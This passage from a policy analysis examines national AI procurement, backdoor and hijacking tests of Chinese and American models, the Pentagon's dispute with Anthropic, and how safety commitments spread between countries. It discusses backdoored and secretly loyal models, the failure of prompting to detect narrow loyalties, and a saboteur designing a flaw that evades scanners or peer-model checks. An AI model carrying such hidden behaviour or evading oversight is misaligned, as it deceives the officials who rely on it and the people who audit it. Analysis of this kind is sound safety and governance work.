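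The assessments also don't show whether the developer put a backdoor in the model, which is what a worried buyer most needs to know. They measured the model's skill at hacking, which shows how dangerous it could be in an attacker's hands, and its resistance to hijacking, which shows how easily an outsider could turn it against its user. CAISI and UK AISI did not report a search for backdoors in any of these three assessments.

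### What they have published about American models

CAISI's reports include American models mainly for comparison. In NIST's list of the centre's announcements, every model named as the subject of an assessment since the start of 2025 is Chinese. In late 2024, by contrast, the centre's predecessor and the British institute published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The centre's official duties, listed under its new name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, reflect this difference. The centre leads assessments of "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. For American developers, it arranges voluntary agreements and tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The description doesn't forbid the centre from looking for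 backdoors in American models, but it names only adversaries' systems as ones to check for them.

There are innocent explanations for the gap in publication. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and report on it, while an American company may share an unreleased model only in confidence. The centre tests American models before release and has agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These tests may be thorough, but officials in other countries, or in American agencies without access to the unpublished results, cannot rely on them.

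Congress has shown the same priorities. From April to November 2026, two House committees used document requests, classified briefings and closed meetings to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models. In the resulting report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true, but those evaluations could also miss hidden behaviour in an American model.

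### The safety records of national developers

Some developers of national models outside the United States and China have made promises about testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies and institutes agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The signatories did not include India's Sarvam, but they did include France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models.

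Naver published its framework within weeks, committing to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American evaluator METR, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Naver but not Mistral or TII. Mistral has also signed the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents.

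Independent ratings mostly leave these developers out. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded five American and three Chinese companies in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, and none scored above a C+.

In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI reported on its tests of two image-reading models from the French developer Mistral. The models were 60 times more likely than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells tools for securing models, so it benefits when tests find faults. The tests covered misuse, not sabotage, but they suggest that a European model isn't automatically better protected than an American one.

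The government institutes do not fill this gap, because they choose models for their capability. UK AISI selected GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for a study of cyber skills because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in that field. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it makes the institutes unlikely to spend months on Falcon, Switzerland's Apertus or Singapore's SEA-LION, all of which Lu and colleagues list as government-backed. A model that is far too weak to design a cyberattack may still be able to slip a flaw into a ministry's software.

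### Whether a protected market weakens testing

A developer with a guaranteed government customer has less to lose by failing a test or skipping one. It also has less need to impress foreign buyers, who might ask harder questions. On this argument, a national preference lowers the pressure to test the models that officials will use most.

However, competition doesn't reliably produce testing either. Chinese open-weight models compete worldwide, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies choose them because they are inexpensive, perform near the frontier and are easy to adapt. GLM-5.3 was released despite its weak safeguards. Customers seem to reward safety less than low cost and ability, perhaps because safety is harder to measure.

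A large government buyer can set requirements that other buyers don't. GSA's final clause lets the government run its own automated tests on any model, and NIST has announced an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that agencies buy through GSA's platform, USAi. South Korea's science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, a domestic developer, over originality, and it could enforce a security rule just as strictly.

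The ministry could do so because it had four other teams. A government with a single national champion is in a weaker position, because rejecting the champion's model would leave it with a foreign model or none, and it will already have told voters that the money was well spent. How hard a buyer can push for tests therefore depends on whether it has an acceptable alternative, which a strict domestic-only rule takes away.

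### Whether several suppliers limit the damage

A government might instead support several domestic models, or mix domestic and foreign ones. Lu and colleagues recommend spreading purchases across suppliers to avoid a single point of failure. If one model turned out to have a backdoor, officials could switch to the others. They could also have one model check another's work.

The protection depends on how independent the models are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government uses three models, each with a 3% chance that someone sabotaged it directly and a 2% chance that it inherited a backdoor from its base model. The chance that any one model is compromised is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or about 4.9%.

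| | Three separate base models | One shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model compromised | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| All three compromised | 0.01% | 2.0% |

If the three models have separate base models, the chance that all three are compromised is 4.9% cubed, or about 0.012%. If they share one, the chance is at least 2%, more than 150 times as high, because a single backdoor reaches all three. A buyer who relied on domestic labels and didn't ask which base model each developer used would miss this shared risk. That is a real possibility in South Korea, where so many developers start from Qwen.

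Using three models instead of one raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If all three have access to the same secret files, one compromised model is enough to leak them. Having several suppliers helps keep a service running and catch errors, but it doesn't protect confidentiality unless each model sees only part of the data.

Even models with no common ancestor tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when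 they shared neither. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes on test questions, some of which may have had a tempting wrong answer. They don't show that a backdoor in one model would appear in another. But they weaken the case for using one model to check another, because a saboteur could choose a type of flaw that most models overlook. For a buyer who wants such a check, it matters more that the models fail in different ways than that they come from different countries.

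### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has treated a leading domestic developer as a supply-chain risk for reasons unrelated to model tampering.

Wei and Shu (2026) report in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir in late 2024. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out certain uses, and early in 2026 the two sides fell out over two of them: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

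The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. Its officials argued that the law and the department's policies already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. It refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

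Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the president's order and the designation under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, and that the law was not meant for a supplier that openly disagrees about a contract. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law, which stayed in force while the case continued. The judges thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than a court's interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the designation was lawful.

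The Pentagon had a real problem, because a military that plans around one model is exposed if the supplier can refuse a task halfway through an operation. Wei and Shu call this "supplier-induced boundary control" and point out that a supplier can cause it without bad intentions, just by updating its terms or its software. But the Pentagon could have dealt with the problem by ending the contract and buying from another supplier, and officials are supposed to rule out milder measures like this before they use the supply-chain power.

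The supply-chain risk label is now weaker evidence that a product is insecure. An allied government that sees a supplier on the American list would want to know whether someone found a hidden function in the product or whether the supplier displeased the Pentagon. Other developers may also have learned to be careful about what they refuse or disclose. A company that finds signs of tampering in its own model needs to report them quickly, but it will be slower to do so if it thinks officials might use the report against it.

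Some cooperation between CAISI and Anthropic continued. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results for two Anthropic models with their outer filters switched off, which it could hardly have obtained without the company's help.

### Multiple vendors and the power to switch off

NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memo on AI in defence and intelligence, blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated reason is to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Having several vendors should also help with continuity of supply, but the memo doesn't address whether their models share data, components or weaknesses.

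The memo lets agencies rely on contract clauses to stop vendors from disabling systems in use or changing them without approval. A vendor that hosts a model could still break the contract and switch it off, unless the agency had its own copy of the weights on machines the vendor can't reach.

The rule on changes would make it harder for a supplier, or a hacker inside the supplier, to send out a tampered update unnoticed, but it could also delay a genuine fix while officials decide whether to approve it. The agencies would need staff who can tell a tampered update from a genuine fix. The memo orders the NSA and the intelligence director to draw up standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems.

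The memo orders an end to contracts and subcontracts held by companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This goes further than the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, when it had to rely on laws written for another purpose. A developer that insists on limits for military use now risks losing subcontracts as well. Agency heads must tell two of the president's senior advisers about any exception within 30 days.

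To address the same problem, Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software that sends tasks to models, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requests human approval for important actions. Any model could then be replaced without rewriting the rest. They have not tested the design. It would not reveal a backdoor that made a model produce plausible but subtly wrong analysis, though it would limit what that model could do by itself and keep a record for investigators.

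### When the buyer is also the promoter and the judge

Governments often promote the domestic models they buy. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement of its DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates" and call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The centre's official duties include working for American dominance of international standards and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and it has published results favourable to a foreign model, finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models. But it has not published a finding of a serious hidden flaw in a leading American model, so nobody can yet say how it would handle one.

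The United States has separated such roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that promotion was getting in the way of safety regulation.

A government can also buy from a developer despite a publicly known fault in its model. In July 2025, days after xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Three other developers received agreements with the same ceiling, so officials may have planned the award long before the posts. The timing shows only that the public failure did not stop the agreement.

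The most worrying conflict of interest arises if the government itself wants a model that is secretly loyal to it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argue that the executive branch has good reason to look for loyalties to a foreign state or a developer, but none to look for loyalties to itself. A model loyal to the executive branch might list the president's preferred option first when a congressional aide asks for ideas, or fail to flag intelligence that incriminates an official.

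The executive branch also has leverage over AI developers, because it awards government contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring competition cases against them. Dillingham and colleagues think it might not have to ask for what it wants, because companies that want approval learn to anticipate what officials would like. They compare this with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

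They offer no evidence that any government has obtained a loyal model in this way, and trying would be risky because some of the engineers who built it might talk. But buying domestic does not reduce the risk of a loyal model and probably increases it, since a government has more influence over its own companies than over foreign ones. NSPM-11 gives limited protection. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but under its terms nobody can enforce it against the government in court. Its rule against unapproved changes applies to vendors and adversaries, and would not stop a change that the executive branch itself approved.

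### Who else could do the testing

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, would look specifically for loyalty to officials, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until the team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, which many officials use in the same form as the public.

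Testing by a congressional team and outside researchers would be an improvement, but its proponents expect too much of it. They suggest that a developer under pressure could reply that testers would discover any hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger failed to find narrow loyalties by prompting, even with strong hints, which shows that testers can't yet do this reliably. A congressional team would need the weights and training records, and developers would resist giving their most valuable secrets to another office. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to use customised models that the public never sees, which limits what outside researchers can test. Congress has its own interests too, and a team that reported to the majority party might look harder for some loyalties than for others.

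Legislative auditors could start sooner. GAO, which works for Congress, showed in its reviews of the Trusted Foundry that it can criticise a favoured domestic supplier arrangement. It could check whether agencies test domestic models as strictly as foreign ones, what they do when a model fails, and how often they grant exceptions under NSPM-11. These checks would show whether agencies were trying to find backdoors, without GAO having to find one itself, although much of the answer might be secret.

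Testing by an ally would put the examiner outside the control of the buyer's own executive branch. The British institute already has suitable skills and some access, since it ran the Kimi K3 comparison with CAISI, including the tests of American models without their outer filters. A British official could embarrass an American department without risking their career, and an American examiner could likewise test a model the British government favoured.

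To get access to a model, an ally would need the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the government it was checking. The ally might also keep a flaw it found secret and exploit it, as Swiss intelligence did with Crypto AG's weak machines. An agreement on testing would therefore have to require the ally to report what it found to someone outside its intelligence services.

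## How safety practices spread between countries and what domestic preference changes

Safety practices spread between countries in several ways. For example, an ally that tests another government's models learns methods it can use at home. A preference for domestic models can block some of these routes, leave others unaffected and occasionally help practices spread.

### Why governments and companies copy one another

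In a 2006 article, the political scientists Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett asked why so many countries had turned to free markets and elections in the late twentieth century. They counted a policy as spreading, or diffusing, when one government's choice depended systematically on earlier choices by others. They distinguished four mechanisms:

- **Coercion.** A powerful state or organisation attaches rewards or penalties, as the International Monetary Fund does when it puts conditions on a loan.
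- **Competition.** A government copies a policy because rivals that have it are winning investment or exports.
- **Learning.** Officials look at results elsewhere and change their minds about what works.
- **Emulation.** A government adopts a policy because respected countries have it, with or without evidence that it works.

Learning and emulation are easy to confuse. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had their own within about a year. No institute had much of a record by then, so the later countries were probably emulating more than learning, although an institute founded in imitation of others can still do good work.

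National preference and a preference for light regulation both spread between countries by the same mechanisms as safety practices. Frazier expected other states to follow the United States towards domestic control of AI. In 2026 all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding, American-backed principles that discourage the creation of new AI regulators.

Rules can also spread through companies. In what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the "Brussels effect", a company that must meet strict EU rules to sell in Europe follows them everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper than several. This requires a large market and a regulator willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, and making separate versions for different countries must be difficult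 or expensive. Companies that already pay to comply may then lobby other governments to impose the same rules on their competitors.

AI models meet the last condition only in part. A developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each country, so its security and its tests for dangerous capabilities benefit customers everywhere. But it can easily vary the filters and instructions it adds after training from country to country.

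### Safeguards that come with an imported model

A government that buys a foreign model also gets the developer's safeguards, even if it has no safety policy of its own. Safeguards can differ greatly between suppliers, as CAISI found when it tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's models and American ones. A rule that moves officials from a leading foreign model to a weaker domestic one could therefore remove protections that the tender did not list, while banning a supplier with poor safeguards has the opposite effect.

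Importing a safeguard doesn't teach the buyer how to build one. A national developer that starts from a foreign open-weight model may also not keep all of that model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning two American models on harmless examples made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Users can also deliberately remove a model's refusals through a technique called abliteration. A ministry that buys a fine-tuned model should have its safeguards retested, even if the base model passed earlier tests.

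### Commitments that apply worldwide

A developer can also promise to follow a practice wherever it sells its models. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company was to publish a framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025, explaining how it would meet these commitments.

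Four more companies joined the original 16. Nine of the 12 with published frameworks in METR's 2025 count were American. The other three were Naver, Canada's Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The remaining six non-American signatories, including Mistral, TII and Zhipu, were not on METR's list.

The French summit is an example of how promoting a national developer can displace safety. Frazier recounts that the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea emphasised shared rules and safety protocols, while French officials devoted substantial resources to showing off Mistral and attracting capital. Mistral had apparently missed the summit's deadline.

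Two further sets of promises followed in late 2026. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
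3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

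The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of test methods and results, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut their models down, including during training.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, which explains the additions but not the omission. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that China, the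 United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

The table shows what eleven developers signed and whether each had published a safety framework. It includes the EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act.

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | Framework published, by METR's 2025 count | EU code, August 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
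|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX (US) | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere (Canada) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
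| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| TII (UAE) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A signed safety commitment is a poor guide to what a company does. Zhipu signed in Seoul but later released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that Anthropic's researchers easily got past. Mistral signed the EU code and joined the Paris Call, while Meta did neither, but Meta had published a safety framework at a time when Mistral had not. Even a published framework is partly a promise, because outsiders often can't tell whether the company followed it when a release date was close.

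By early December, the White House Accord had produced mostly deadlines. The six companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that a French safety group complained that it "lacks teeth".

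The two texts have much in common, although Washington endorsed only one. The accord calls for an external auditor without qualification, whereas developers under the Paris Call support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so practices they adopt for one will probably also count towards the other. This matters because the American government has openly rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

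Foreign customers of the six American companies could benefit from the accord's controls, because these apply while a company trains and runs its models. But the auditors report to the company's board, so a ministry in Ottawa or Seoul would have to ask for their findings in its contract. A domestic-only rule would leave a government without such a contract, and in that respect would weaken the influence of foreign commitments.

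A government could compensate by imposing commitments on the developers it funds. South Korea's ministry, for example, could require every team in its national project to publish a framework like Naver's and report each year on whether it had complied. Many governments may not want to impose such commitments. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford found that commitments framed around catastrophic risks have little appeal in much of the world, where officials worry more about development and AI displacing informal workers. A government with those priorities might find it easier to support tests for fraud or unreliable advice, and could later have the same testers assess severe risks.

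### Rules for entering a market

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a market-access rule for frontier models. It applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show that they comply with the act in some other way.

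The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the list.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of calculations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a national model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the threshold, so the chapter would not normally cover it. A government that moves from a frontier model to a smaller domestic one might thus lose the benefit of the chapter's requirements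 for security and incident reporting. Those requirements would have been useful to the buyer even though the smaller model may well be less dangerous in an attacker's hands.

National preference shrinks the market that foreign companies can enter by following a country's safety rules. In the EU, most of that market would remain, because public bodies' purchases of all goods and services come to only around 14% of the economy. Even if ministries preferred European models, a foreign developer would still have reason to comply with the AI Act so that it could sell to private customers. National preference matters more when a government sets safety conditions only in its own contracts, because the suppliers it has barred have no commercial reason to meet them.

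Purchasing rules spread safety practices better if any supplier can qualify by meeting them. The origin rules in GSA's contracts discourage many foreign developers from bidding, but the June 2026 draft also set out separate duties for the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Pullin and colleagues report that contractors would have had to give at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes, such as replacing a model. A large American developer that set up a system for this could offer the same notice to customers abroad at little extra cost.

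### Reporting changes made for foreign law

The same draft contained a reporting duty that might discourage selling a single version of a model worldwide. According to Pullin and colleagues' summary, the contractor had to report, within 30 days of winning a contract, any modification or configuration of the model made to comply with "non-US federal government statutes, regulations, or policies". This clearly covers foreign law and, read literally, might also cover the laws of American states, such as California's rules for frontier developers.

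Suppose an American developer trains its model to refuse a category of dangerous chemistry questions because a European regulator requires it. The developer would ordinarily keep the change in every version, so American agencies would get the safer model too. The draft didn't forbid this, but reporting the change could attract attention. The government could run unannounced tests for ideological bias using undisclosed benchmarks, and a contractor that lost its contract for bias might also have to pay for removing the system. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the change out of an American version so that it would have nothing to report.

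Let *s* be the yearly cost of maintaining a separate American version, *c* the yearly cost of keeping the European change in the American product, and *n* the expected yearly cost of reporting that change. The company saves money with a single version when *c* + *n* is less than *s*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *s* is $5 million and *c* is $1 million. If the company sees a 3% chance that the report will lose it a contract worth $100 million, *n* is $3 million, and a single version costs $4 million, which is less than splitting the product. At 5%, *n* is $5 million, a single version costs $6 million, and the company has reason to split. The two options cost the same at 4%, so even a small perceived chance of losing a large contract could undo the Brussels effect for that safeguard.

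This problem would not affect many frontier safety practices, because a developer can publish a risk framework, report incidents to a European regulator or guard its weights more closely without modifying or configuring the model. The reporting duty mainly affects refusals, filters and instructions. It could also encourage companies to describe a change as their own policy, since they only have to report changes made to comply with a law.

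GSA probably wants these reports because an agency has a legitimate interest in knowing whether another government influenced the answers its staff receive. The reports would also be useful evidence about security, since CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that training a model to satisfy political rules might make the code it writes less secure. They would also give the administration, which objects to foreign regulation of American technology companies, a record of what those rules had changed.

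GSA could keep most of the benefit by separating changes that restrict political content from those that reduce a recognised danger, such as a model helping someone make chemical weapons. It could ask suppliers to disclose both kinds but state that the second would not count against them. The two kinds would sometimes be hard to tell apart, since governments often describe censorship as safety. An allied government could reasonably ask for the same information about changes made at the US government's request.

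### Joint testing and staff exchange

Government AI testing institutes can pass on methods without involving companies or legislatures. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as its first members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

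Its first three joint exercises were mainly attempts to learn how to test models consistently:

- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.
- A larger group then tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see how well their safeguards worked outside English.
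- In 2025 members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

Members worked together on these exercises and found that small differences in translation or settings can alter the results, which matters to a government that plans to rely on an ally's test. None of the exercises was a search for backdoors, and a joint test doesn't oblige a government to change what it buys.

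The second exercise also shows that countries can jointly test a national developer's model. France backs Mistral, and the French institute belonged to the network that tested its model. Countries with their own language models may have more to contribute, because they employ people who can recognise a dangerous answer in Korean or Kiswahili. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 differed because both governments were examining a rival's product.

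Domestic preference could strengthen joint testing if each country contributed its own developers' models. It hinders joint testing when a government treats those models as secrets and closes off research on them, as Frazier fears. Staffing rules can also hinder it. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to explore exchanging personnel, but a visiting tester is of limited use if only citizens with a clearance may see the model. A government can vet its developer's staff to prevent sabotage and still admit an allied tester to a supervised room if it plans for this when writing the security rules.

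Under the Paris Call, signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. This would help countries outside the network most, since few of them could repeat the tests. How much they learn will depend on what each government considers sensitive, and a government may be more likely to withhold bad results about a company it has funded.

### Certificates that other countries accept

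Governments have long bought security products from abroad under an arrangement that lets them accept one another's evaluations. The evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as firewalls and smart cards. A company pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national body checks the work and issues a certificate, which other members accept without repeating the evaluation. The arrangement began in 1998 with Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and now has about 30 members.

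The standard has seven levels of assurance, and members originally recognised each other's certificates up to the fourth. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to the second, unless the product meets requirements that members wrote together for that type of product. Laboratories examine source code at the fourth level but not at the second. So states are willing to rely on foreign laboratories for fairly basic checks, but want a jointly written test before relying on them for more. Some European states accept higher levels among themselves.

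The arrangement let members keep their national suppliers and security policies. Members may refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds. Spain's certification body has approved some Huawei equipment, but this did not oblige the United States to lift its ban. China is not a member, but it adopted the standard's text as a national standard, so the method spread to a country whose certificates the members don't recognise.

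Government purchasing gave the scheme much of its influence. American policy generally requires commercial security products for national security systems to be certified against an approved set of requirements, and foreign companies can earn certification. A government that wants shared AI tests could likewise require all bidders, domestic and foreign, to pass them, and could still prefer a domestic supplier among those that do.

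AI certificates would have to be limited to modest claims at first. A laboratory could certify that a model resisted a defined set of hijacking attacks, that its safeguards met a minimum score, and that the installed weights matched the version it had tested. It could not honestly certify that the model had no backdoor. A Common Criteria evaluation can take many months, and certificates apply to a particular version, so a frequently updated model would often lack a current certificate unless the laboratory could retest it quickly. Members would also need to inspect one another's laboratories, as they do under the Common Criteria, or developers would look for the most lenient one.

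The Paris Call commits signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording would let a Canadian authority accept a British test without adopting British law. But if every authority recognised only its own standard, the same wording could justify a separate set of tests in each country.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers. These included rivals, which a country has less obvious reasons to help than allies. A central example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a warhead.

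In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about these locks. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the basic idea was simple enough for Soviet engineers to develop themselves. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together much more closely on securing nuclear material, after their scientists had built trust through visits and joint projects. American officials were less forthcoming with China and Pakistan. They refused Chinese requests for help with locks in the 1990s, and after 2001 they gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its weapons but withheld more sensitive designs.

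Ding's explanation depends largely on how complex the technology is. A state can share a simple idea without revealing much about its own weapons. Sharing more complex technology requires detailed designs and practical know-how, which experts can pass on only by working together. Governments allow this only when those experts have established some trust.

The recipient country can also be suspicious. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American locks for nuclear weapons might contain a secret "kill switch". The foreign safety device was itself a supply-chain risk, so it was safer for Pakistan to copy the idea than to import the locks.

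A government that insists on a domestic AI model can adopt another country's test for hijacking, or its rules for guarding model weights, without installing foreign software. A developer can describe a filter's purpose and failure rate while keeping the filter itself private. Some methods are riskier to share. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and an attacker who knows exactly how a backdoor scanner works can design a backdoor to evade it.

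An important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that an AI developer may gain customers from a competitor's safety failure, whereas both superpowers had a strong interest in preventing an accidental launch by the other. Companies are therefore more likely to share methods for preventing harms that would damage all of them, such as an agent escaping control, than methods that give their own products an advantage in reliability.

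### Conditions for combining the two

Suppose Canada bought models for its public services only from Cohere, and Japan only from Sakana AI. The two governments could still agree on one set of tests for hijacking, leaks and dangerous assistance without having to buy foreign models. A laboratory in each country would run the tests, and each government would accept the other's results for ordinary office work but do its own checks for defence.

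This would work only if a bad test result could stop a government from using its domestic supplier's model. If Canada kept using Cohere's model after a bad result, Japan would have little reason to trust a Canadian certificate. Canada would therefore need an emergency alternative, perhaps an older approved model or temporary permission to buy from an ally. The laboratories would also need access to the version officials use and enough independence to publish bad results about a domestic supplier.

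The two governments would have to exempt shared safety research from the secrecy that covers everything else. Frazier proposes that each country set aside a fixed share of its military AI budget, such as 5%, for a domestic institution that works on public problems. Countries with similar institutions could then collaborate on selected projects without giving up control of their main models. Frazier has health and climate in mind, but such an institution could also maintain open tests and train foreign evaluators.

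Someone has to pay for the tests and require them. A small domestic developer may be unable to afford separate tests for ten governments, so a single certificate accepted by all of them would help it more than it would help Google or OpenAI. National developers that hope to export have a commercial reason to want such a certificate, and the governments funding them could require it before the next payment.

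## Whether access to foreign models can be traded for safety commitments

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, including access by US allies. One proposed response is a trade in which countries that produce frontier models would guarantee access to them, and countries that buy them would accept safety and security commitments in return. If this worked, a government would have less need for a national model as insurance, and its demand for foreign AI would help safety practices spread. But the cutoff made buyers less likely to believe such a guarantee.

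### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

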